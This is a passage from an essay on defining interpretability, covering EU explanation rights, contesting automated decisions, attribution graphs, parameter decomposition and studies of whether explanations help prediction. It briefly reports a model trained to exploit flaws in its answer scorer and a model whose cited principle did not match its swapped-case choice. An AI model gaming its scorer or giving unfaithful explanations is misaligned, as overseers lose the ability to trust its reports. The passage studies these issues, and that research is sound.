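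In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in the data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

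The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The ruling is also closer to the per-decision definition than to decomposability, since it accepts something like a counterfactual explanation and does not accept the algorithm alone. The customer must be able to challenge the decision, but the Court recognised that she may not be the right person to check everything. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

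The expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive more than a description, including her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. He also asked for a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the other information. This list is a small version of the auditor's pooled cases.

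The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as access to essential services, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, it applies even if a human makes the decision based on the system's output, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes.

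It is not entirely clear when the EU AI Act's Article 86 began to apply. An online edition of *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, but it predates the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 that postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue until December 2027 that no system yet falls under it.

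### Whether one explanation is enough to contest a decision

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and should be reversed. This differs from recourse, which means accepting the decision and finding out how to get a different one next time. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations are of little use for contesting decisions, even if the explanations are faithful and the applicant's intuitions are correct.

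Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her at £30,010. She objects that two people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Similarly, if LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise her chances, the model's estimates for applicants like her are probably flawed, but her own refusal may still be correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender has little reason to reverse a decision because of an error in similar cases.

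They recommend three other kinds of evidence, one of which is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender repeats its training procedure with different arbitrary choices and gets twenty models that it has no reason to rank. If 14 refuse the applicant and 6 approve her, at least 6 are wrong, whichever decision is correct. A model picked at random from the twenty therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The calculation assumes that her data are accurate and that the lender's actual model was picked at random in this way.

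Another kind is proof that the lender's data about her are wrong. To find this out, she needs to see the data and be able to ask what the model would have decided with the correct values. The last kind is evidence that the model never considered, such as the earlier drafts of an essay that a student produces when accused of cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses extra evidence optimally will make no more errors on average than one who ignores it. They also argue that the GDPR already entitles people to much of this, because it lets them express their point of view and requires companies to correct inaccurate data.

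Supplying such evidence would be expensive, and access to the model could reveal trade secrets. They reply that if a company cannot support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate those decisions. That is reasonable for loans and jobs, but harder to defend for a €10 phone contract.

Bordt and colleagues are more pessimistic because the lender also chooses which explanation to give. With a common type of model trained on the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had reached the same decision. The applicant has little basis for objecting to the lender's choice, because there is no accepted standard for which counterfactual is the right one.

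There is also a good case for counterfactual explanations. Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals are easy to produce, work for any model and require no statistical training. Psychologists have found that between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about what might have happened. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview can plan for it. On one philosophical account that Huang and Grote discuss, recourse is valuable because it lets people plan in this way, since they can run their lives only if they understand how institutions will respond.

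Counterfactuals can also reveal errors. If the lender's file omitted the loan applicant's guarantor, she would notice the mistake from a letter saying "with a guarantor, you would have got the loan". She would not notice it from a letter that mentioned only income and debt, but a copy of her file would reveal it in either case. Huang and Grote accept that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, for which an explanation could be enough by itself. An honest admission that ethnicity counted against an applicant would give her strong grounds for a challenge, whether or not the prediction was accurate.

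Both groups recommend much the same thing, which is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The loan applicant could enter her file with a guarantor, or without the debt, and seven such questions would reveal the model's decisions for every other kind of applicant. With thirty features she could not come close to covering every kind, but she could still test the changes she cares about, including a change of ethnicity if the model records it. She would have to trust that the answers came from the model used to refuse her, though a regulator with access to the lender's system could verify this.

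## Tracing one output through the inside of a neural network

A regulator with access to a lender's neural network could submit test applications and also examine the intermediate calculations that led to a refusal. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of such calculations, and some of its best-known work explains a single output at a time. That work is mostly about language models, which write by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Each choice is a classification, in which a model with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens sorts the text so far into one of 50,277 classes.

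### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed how to draw an attribution graph. The graph is a diagram of the steps a model took from one prompt to one token.

To draw the diagram, the researchers need parts that a person can name. The network's own units, called neurons, are hard to name because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the layers that process information at each position in the text. They call its units features, but these are different from input features such as income. Training penalises the second network for using many features at once. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, about 235 of the 30 million features are active on an average token. The researchers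 label a feature by reading passages on which it is active.

When the researchers substituted the imitation throughout a smaller, 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. To study one prompt, they add back the differences between the imitation and the original model as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

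A language model also has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The researchers record how much each head draws on each position for this prompt and hold those values fixed. After these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

With attention fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input to later features. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

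A = aₛ · w,

where aₛ is how active s is on this prompt and w is the weight of the connection. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph is a chain of additive attributions, one for each internal step.

A small network can make the eight loan decisions with one hidden unit, U = max(0, I − D). Its score is U + G, and it approves a loan when the score is above one half. For an applicant with a steady income (I = 1), no debt (D = 0) and no guarantor (G = 0), the connection from income to U has a strength of 1 × 1 = 1, and the connection from debt to U has a strength of 0 × (−1) = 0. U is therefore 1 and adds 1 to the score, so the graph for this approval runs from income to U to "approve".

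In a language model, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output, directly or through intermediate steps. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

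### A multiple-choice question

In one published case, the prompt asks Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. In the original attribution graph, the main connection ran from the letter B in the list of options to the letter B in the answer. This shows that the model copied the letter, but not why it copied B instead of A or C. That depended on the attention heads, which attended to option B, and the method treats where they attend as given.

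Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and draws more on positions with higher scores. If qᵢ and kⱼ are the activations of features at the current and the earlier position, the score is

Σ qᵢ · kⱼ · wᵢⱼ,

plus terms for constant biases and reconstruction errors. The head's own weights determine wᵢⱼ. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contributed most.

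For the World War II question, a fairly small set of heads carried the letter B to the answer. Their scores depended on "correct answer" features on the text of option B. A constant term biased these heads towards correct answers on any prompt, and features indicating that the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer strengthened this bias. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, which changed the model's answer.

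The graph explains how the model turned a judgement that 1945 is correct into the letter B, but not how it reached that judgement, which is what most people would want to know. The "correct answer" features seem to arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war, together with features for the question, but error nodes hide the details.

The case also doesn't establish how language models answer multiple-choice questions in general. A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues from experiments on the Llama 3 models that such features are not enough. Some of its prompts list the options before the question. These models read from left to right, so they process the options before seeing the question, and no feature at that point can mark an option as correct. The author concedes that the analysis covered only the attention heads with the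 largest direct effects and could have missed a "correct answer" mechanism that works indirectly. Both findings could be right, since they concern different models and partly different prompts.

### How much of the computation a graph captures

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to a wide range of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of them. They say even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If interpretability is the share of a model's decisions that people can explain, this model would score about 25%, although the researchers picked the prompts and judged which results were satisfying.

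Pruning a graph makes it easier to read but reduces how much it explains. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from interpretable features rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs against interventions in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. They also disturbed the original model and its substitute in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more trustworthy about single steps than about long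 chains.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, suggests that the field still has no agreed way of judging such results. According to the review, studies often report carefully selected examples without giving failures or the share of cases covered. Researchers often call an internal mechanism a faithful explanation of a behaviour if the mechanism is both necessary and sufficient for that behaviour, but this is hard to show because networks have redundant pathways. Removing one part at a time can miss these pathways, just as replacing the loan applicant's answers one at a time made her income and debt look irrelevant.

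Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for judging explanations. An explanation should match the effects of interventions, cover most of the behaviour, and hold up when the random seed or the wording of the prompt changes. The parts it identifies should be necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. People should also be able to use it, for example to predict what the model will do on new inputs. Attribution graphs have some evidence on the first two criteria, but a graph for a single prompt can't by itself show that an explanation holds up when the seed or wording changes.

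### Why the graph is still local

Even a perfect attribution graph would explain only one token of one answer. Its attention values and error nodes are specific to one prompt, so another prompt would need a new graph. Ameisen and colleagues call the graph "locally valid" and compare the substitute model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and departs from it further away. As with other local surrogates, users can't tell from the graph how much the input can change before the explanation stops being accurate.

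The graph also shows only features that were active. In the small loan network, U receives a total input of −1 for the refused applicant with a debt, no steady income and no guarantor, so U is 0. The guarantor input is also 0. No active unit feeds the score, so the graph of her refusal is empty. The network refused her because U and the guarantor input were both inactive, which the graph cannot show.

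Approvals have a related problem. The graph for the applicant with a steady income and nothing else omits debt because debt contributed nothing. A network with U = I, which ignores debts, would produce the same graph, so someone who saw only the graph could not tell whether a debt would have led to a rejection.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case of suppression in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, but a familiar name suppresses them. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball", and an ordinary graph for that answer would not show the model's default tendency to decline.

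The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an unknown person, Michael Batkin, which the model declined to answer. When they activated the "known answer" features on the second prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the change is inside the network. But the researchers had to guess which comparison would be revealing, because the model has tens of millions of inactive features and any of them could have mattered.

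### Splitting up the weights instead

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for parts of a network that stay the same for every input. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), activation-based methods can show what was active on a given input and what it did, but do not yet give a standard way to divide the model itself into a small set of reusable mechanisms. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to do this by writing the network's weights as a sum of components. The goal resembles decomposability, but researchers have to find the parts before they can try to understand them.

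The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Because of this last requirement, researchers use the network's individual decisions to find components that are meant to describe the network as a whole.

The small loan network has three main weights, which connect income to U, debt to U, and the guarantor to the score. For the applicant with only a steady income, approval depends on the first weight, and removing the other two changes nothing. For an applicant with a steady income and a debt, refusal depends on the second, because without it U would rise to 1. For an applicant with only a guarantor, approval depends on the third. All three mechanisms are fixed parts of the network, but no single case reveals them all, so finding them requires looking at the cases together.

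Mechanisms in larger networks rarely correspond to single weights, so the methods have to learn the components and their importance together. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the network's output, keeps the k components that contributed most, and trains them to reproduce that output.

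Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified several problems with this version. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The method works only when its settings, including k, fall within a narrow range, and researchers would not usually know the right k in advance. Gradients are also often poor estimates of what the output depends on, so errors in explaining single inputs could lead the method to the wrong global parts.

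The researchers' own method tests a component's importance by removing it. A small extra network predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. If g is 0, the component can be removed without changing the output. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. It also pushes g towards 0, so g stays high only where the network needs the component. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

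In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete language model, though a tiny one by current standards, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used. The model needed an average of 205 pieces for each token, or 2% of those in use. Many pieces had a recognisable role, and the researchers changed how the model predicted emoticons by editing one of them.

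They also made the removal test stricter. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so under a lenient test, both would count as unimportant even though the network was using them. The stricter method searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. This matters for combining explanations of different inputs, because each explanation leaves out whatever the method marks as unimportant for that input.

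With all the pieces in place, the reassembled model predicts text almost as well as the original. With only the pieces marked as important for each token, it does no better than the original did after 12% of its training. Damaging removals found by a short search changed the output probabilities moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but those found by a search sixteen times as long changed them far more (a KL divergence of 40). Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every such search, because the most damaging combinations are extremely rare, but they expect that future versions can do much better.

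### Can piecemeal explanations make a system safe?

In a 2024 paper, *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook describe much research on explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which separate methods explain separate aspects of a system. They argue that these piecemeal explanations do not show how the trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding. They recommend the approach of the life sciences, where researchers coordinate different methods to discover how the parts of an organism work together.

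The argument is strong because preventing accidents requires predicting a system's future decisions as well as explaining its past ones. An attribution graph meets only half of Kästner and Crook's demand, since it describes how internal parts work together but only for a single prompt.

One reply is that researchers can combine traces of single outputs into general claims. Ameisen and colleagues first traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one path worked out the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. They then examined the relevant features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found a more general version of the same structure. Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that consistently influenced the model's refusals.

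They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 test prompts formatted as a conversation, but in only one of the same 100 texts without that formatting. If the prompts are typical, this is good evidence that the feature is active in nearly all of the model's conversations, and no single trace could have provided it.

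Assembling traces is harder outside such narrow domains. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore show different features that appear to do the same thing. A component can also do several things. Kamath and colleagues found that heads that help the model check whether a banana is yellow also help it check whether 18 + 5 = 23, and they generally expect the heads they label to do other things on a wider range of text.

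The reply shows that piecemeal research can lead researchers to understand larger parts of a system. But the per-decision definition is still inadequate as a standard for safety, because it doesn't require anyone to combine the piecemeal findings.

### Showing presence and showing absence

A single trace can be enough to show that a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs". In one, they described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model chose visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease. This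 is strong evidence that the model can form an unstated diagnosis and use it to choose an answer, even if it handles other prompts differently.

Evidence from interventions isn't conclusive, because they can push features far beyond their normal range. In their experiments on unknown names, Lindsey and colleagues needed interventions that were large compared with the features' ordinary activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

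Safety often requires showing that a mechanism is absent, for example that a model never treats people differently because of their ethnicity. A trace without such a mechanism shows at most that it played no visible part in one output. Suppose the mechanism operates on one prompt in a hundred and appears in the graph a quarter of the time when it does. The chance of missing it in graphs of 100 random prompts would be (1 − 1/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. Getting that chance down to 5% would take about 1,200 graphs. If the mechanism responds only to a rare phrase, even 1,200 graphs would probably miss it.

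If the weights were decomposed into components that add up to the whole network, and people understood each component and how they interact, they could in principle search the components for a forbidden mechanism instead of waiting for a prompt that triggers it. The 2026 decomposition is not yet good enough for this, even for a very small model. Some combinations of components labeled unimportant can drastically change the output, so a search limited to the important ones could miss the mechanism.

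## Rival definitions tested on the same cases

The per-decision definition of interpretability suits a loan applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her. A safety engineer who needs to rule out a dangerous mechanism has to understand something different about the model. Rival definitions address other needs than the applicant's, and some philosophers doubt that the word needs a definition at all.

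### Predicting the model

The easiest rival to test is simulatability. Lipton's version requires that a person be able to work through the model's calculations, but experimenters usually ask only whether people can predict its output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue for a definition of this kind. Nobody can observe interpretability directly, so they would judge it by what users can do with a model rather than by what its designers find intuitive.

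Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turned the idea into a formal definition, inference equivariance. Let m be the model, h the rule by which a user reaches her own answer, and τ a translation from the model's terms into hers. The model is interpretable to her if

h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x.

On the left, the user receives a translated input and works out the answer herself. On the right, the model computes the answer and someone then translates it. The two answers must always match.

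In the loan example, τ turns G = 1 into "has a guarantor" and a score of 1 into "approve". A clerk who knows the lender's rule predicts every decision correctly. One who thinks the lender approves everyone with a guarantor and nobody else is right about seven of the eight kinds of applicant, so the model is partially interpretable to him. If the translation were bad, so that the clerk's files used the same word for having a guarantor and for lacking one, no rule would let him predict every decision.

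Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle under this definition. That brings back the trivialisation problem, because a user who runs her own copy of a neural network satisfies the equation. The definition distinguishes between models only if someone limits the user's resources, for example to a pencil and ten minutes.

The equation is also hard to check, because an image of just 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The proposed remedy is to describe inputs by a few concepts that contain everything relevant to the decision. If a lender's file has thirty yes/no columns but only income, debt and the guarantor matter, there are only eight combinations to check. However, someone first has to establish that the other 27 columns make no difference.

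Inference equivariance also concerns results, not the reasons for them. A clerk who uses the weighted sum predicts every decision of the loan tree correctly, although the tree contains no weights.

### Whether explanations help people predict

Experiments suggest that explanations of single decisions help people predict a model's behavior only a little, and not reliably. If such explanations did make models predictable, the per-decision definition and simulatability would mostly agree in practice.

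The largest study tested whole models rather than explanations of single outputs. In four experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

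In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw two features and their weights were best at predicting the model's output. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although on average they would have done better by accepting them.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment with 750 people found the same result. In the fourth experiment, a note about the apartment's odd layout almost removed the difference, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. The participants were members of the public estimating prices, so engineers inspecting a classifier might do better.

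Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of single decisions. They recruited 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics and collected more than 2,100 predictions about classifiers that labelled film reviews or people's incomes. The students studied examples and predicted the classifier's output, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The researchers balanced the cases that the classifier got right and wrong, so nobody could succeed by guessing the true answer.

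LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (with a margin of error of 9 points), from an average of about 71%. A method that shows the most similar learned example raised accuracy by almost 10 points when students predicted the effect of changing an input. The other results for these two methods and three others were inconclusive. Even these two gains are uncertain, because the study reports 20 comparisons and about one would look significant by chance alone. The students' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped.

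In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how correct the explanations were. Their 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial charts. Each chart had a highlighted region that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that determined the class. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

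Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when researchers asked what the AI had used, which is a problem for any definition that equates understanding with prediction. The study is weaker evidence on whether explanations help at all, because every group received highlighting.

When a language model explains its own answers, people may gain more confidence than accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of those questions. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion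 that applied directly to the new question.

Some studies that use language models as the predictors have found larger benefits. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five predictor models then guessed the answers for similar cases, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured

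gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. A rise from 70% to 78%, for example, is a gain of 8/30, or 27%. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

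The benefit also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from two Qwen models' explanations on a different set of cases. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but harmed strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

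*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) showed that using language models as predictors has its own pitfalls. The researchers balanced their test cases so that a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, language models that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations improved these scores little. When the researchers replaced the class names with codes to force the predictors to use the explanations, the best "explanation" was one that only named the predicted class and so gave away the code.

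This doesn't undermine the gains Mayne and colleagues found, because they compared each predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. But those gains may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model and the human volunteers made the same yes/no prediction only about 60% of the time. So far, there is only weak evidence that explaining a model's decisions makes it predictable to people.

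### Readable models and small substitutes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of producing separate explanations for opaque ones. Hase and Bansal summarise this view as calling a model interpretable if people can directly understand its computations. Rudin argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. The paper gives possible examples of interpretable models from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

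A simple argument supports this view for surrogates. If a surrogate matches the opaque model on every input, the lender can replace the original with the surrogate. Otherwise, the surrogate is wrong about some applicants, who have no way of knowing. The argument doesn't work against counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of an opaque model.

Lipton warns that building transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving healthcare if opaque models would predict more accurately.

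*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) allows a model to be opaque, as long as a shallow decision tree can imitate it. The tree is built from a family of simple tests, such as whether income exceeds £30,000. A classifier is approximable if, for every distribution of inputs and every error rate ε above zero, some finite tree of such tests disagrees with it on at most a share ε of the inputs. It is interpretable if the tree's depth also has a limit that depends on ε but not on the distribution, at least when ε is small.

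Suppose a classifier accepts every point inside a circle. A decision tree that tests only a point's height can't approximate it, because points inside and outside the circle can have the same height. A tree that tests which side of a straight line a point falls on can approximate it, but is likely to need more tests as the inputs crowd around the circle's edge. If no inputs fall in a narrow band just outside the circle, a polygon whose sides lie within the band separates the classes perfectly, so a tree of fixed depth is enough.

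Bressan and colleagues prove that if the tests are simple in a technical sense and a classifier is interpretable at all, then trees of some fixed depth can reach any accuracy on any distribution. The definition is appealing because one small tree could describe a whole model.

But a fixed depth can still be large. A tree that tests all thirty yes/no features on a form can reproduce any classifier that uses them, so every such classifier counts as interpretable, even if its tree needs a billion endpoints. The definition needs a maximum depth to be useful. The theorem also concerns only whether a tree exists, not how to find it.

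### Interpreting an explanation, or dropping the word

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) treat explaining and interpreting as different activities. They argue that people can already explain any neural network's output. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. One explanation lists every weight, the image's pixel values and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class, and the classification follows by deduction. More layers would make this explanation longer and harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation.

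On this account, interpretation turns an explanation into one that is easier to understand. A researcher might restrict the explanation to one patient, approximate it with a simpler function, or replace an unexplained variable v with "radiologically white tissue".

If Erasmus and colleagues are right, every model already meets a definition that requires only an explanation of each decision. Miller's wording avoids this objection because it requires an observer to understand the cause of the decision. Erasmus and colleagues don't specify how understandable an explanation has to be, and because they allow approximations, an interpretation can be clear but partly false.

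Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the common belief that opaque algorithms pose an important "black box problem". It argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so the term is of little use in solving the problems that lead people to demand it. As Erasmus and colleagues describe the position, people who search for a definition treat making networks more transparent as the only solution, although there are others. For instance, auditors can test a model for discrimination with paired applications, without making it more transparent.

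In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly treats opacity in medicine as a problem only insofar as it threatens particular purposes, such as making sure that a model works on new patients.

Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other solutions compelling but see no reason to give up on defining interpretability. They are right, because people sometimes want understanding for its own sake. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her will not be satisfied by proof that the model is accurate and fair. Lipton's pluralism keeps the word but requires every claim about interpretability to specify a definition. This avoids most of the confusion, but people still have to decide which definition suits which claim.

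### Where the verdicts split

The table applies the per-decision definition and four rivals to the five models used earlier to test decomposability. Krishnan's position yields no verdict on any of them, and under Lipton's the verdict depends on which definition the speaker has chosen.

| Model | Can people explain each decision? | Can people predict it? | Is it readable by construction? | Can a shallow tree imitate it? | Can people make its explanations clearer? |
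|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with ten curves | yes | yes, with the graphs | yes | only if one test can combine features | yes, by drawing the curves |
| Balanced tree with 10,000 readable nodes | yes | with the printed tree, but not from memory | in form, but it is huge | yes, 12 or 13 tests deep | yes, by showing one path |
| Linear model on anonymised features | the arithmetic only | yes, in coded terms | no | yes, if a test can be a weighted sum | only with the list of names |
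| Nearest-neighbour classifier | by pointing to similar cases | yes, if it stores few examples | if the examples are readable | depends on the stored examples | if someone can name what the cases share |
| Local distillation | the final sum only | no, without running the teacher | no, because of the teacher | unknown until someone finds a tree | for the final sum only |

The additive model is the easiest to read, but how hard it is to imitate with a tree depends on which tests count as simple. If each curve has eight steps, a tree that tests one feature at a time may need three tests per curve, or 30 in all, and could have a billion endpoints. If a single test can compare the sum of the curves with the threshold, one test is enough.

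The verdict on the huge tree depends on how its complexity is measured. Bressan and colleagues say their theory is about understanding whole models, yet they mainly measure a tree by its depth, the length of its longest path. By that measure the tree looks small, although 13 levels allow up to 8,192 endpoints. They extend their results to other measures of complexity, including circuit size, and a measure of total size would make the same tree look enormous.

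Predictability depends on what the person is allowed to look at. A clerk with a printed copy of the tree satisfies inference equivariance for every applicant. Hase and Bansal's students could not look back at their examples while predicting, and nobody could remember 5,000 rules under that restriction. Letting the clerk consult the tree is reasonable for checking individual decisions. It is too lenient as a test of understanding the whole model, because someone who can look up any answer may still not know what sort of people the lender refuses.

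With local distillation, the disagreement is about what counts as part of the model. The final equation is readable by construction, but the decision function also includes the opaque teacher model.

Miller's wording leaves it unclear whether adding up the terms of the equation is enough to explain a refusal, because the applicant would then understand the last step that led to the refusal but not the step before it.

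### What would make a definition the best one

Researchers use "interpret" and "explain" in incompatible ways, so ordinary usage gives no basis for choosing between these definitions. Gambhir and colleagues hold that people have to interpret a model, at least partly, before they can explain it. Erasmus and colleagues hold the reverse, that interpretation starts from an explanation. Hase and Bansal don't distinguish the two terms.

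A good definition should also separate interpretable models from the rest. Most of these definitions count almost every model as interpretable unless they limit the user's time, the tree's depth or the length of the explanation. Readability by construction needs a limit too, because even a tree with a billion nodes has a readable form. Choosing a sensible limit requires knowing who will use the model and what for.

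The remaining criterion is fitness for a purpose. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data misses something they care about, so a definition should capture whatever is missing. Sometimes little is missing. Gambhir and colleagues note that physicists who train a model to speed up an established simulation can use a black box if it reproduces the simulation's results. Scientists who have to reproduce each other's work need far more interpretability.

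The per-decision definition is the best of the three for an appeal, as long as it requires explanations to be true. Lipton suggests that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it gives clear reasons that could be shown to be false and a way to challenge them. The huge tree does well because an applicant can check each test on her path against her own records. Being able to predict the model would help her plan a new application. A small tree that imitates the model is the least suitable basis for an appeal, because it may be wrong about her case even if it matches 99% of the model's decisions.

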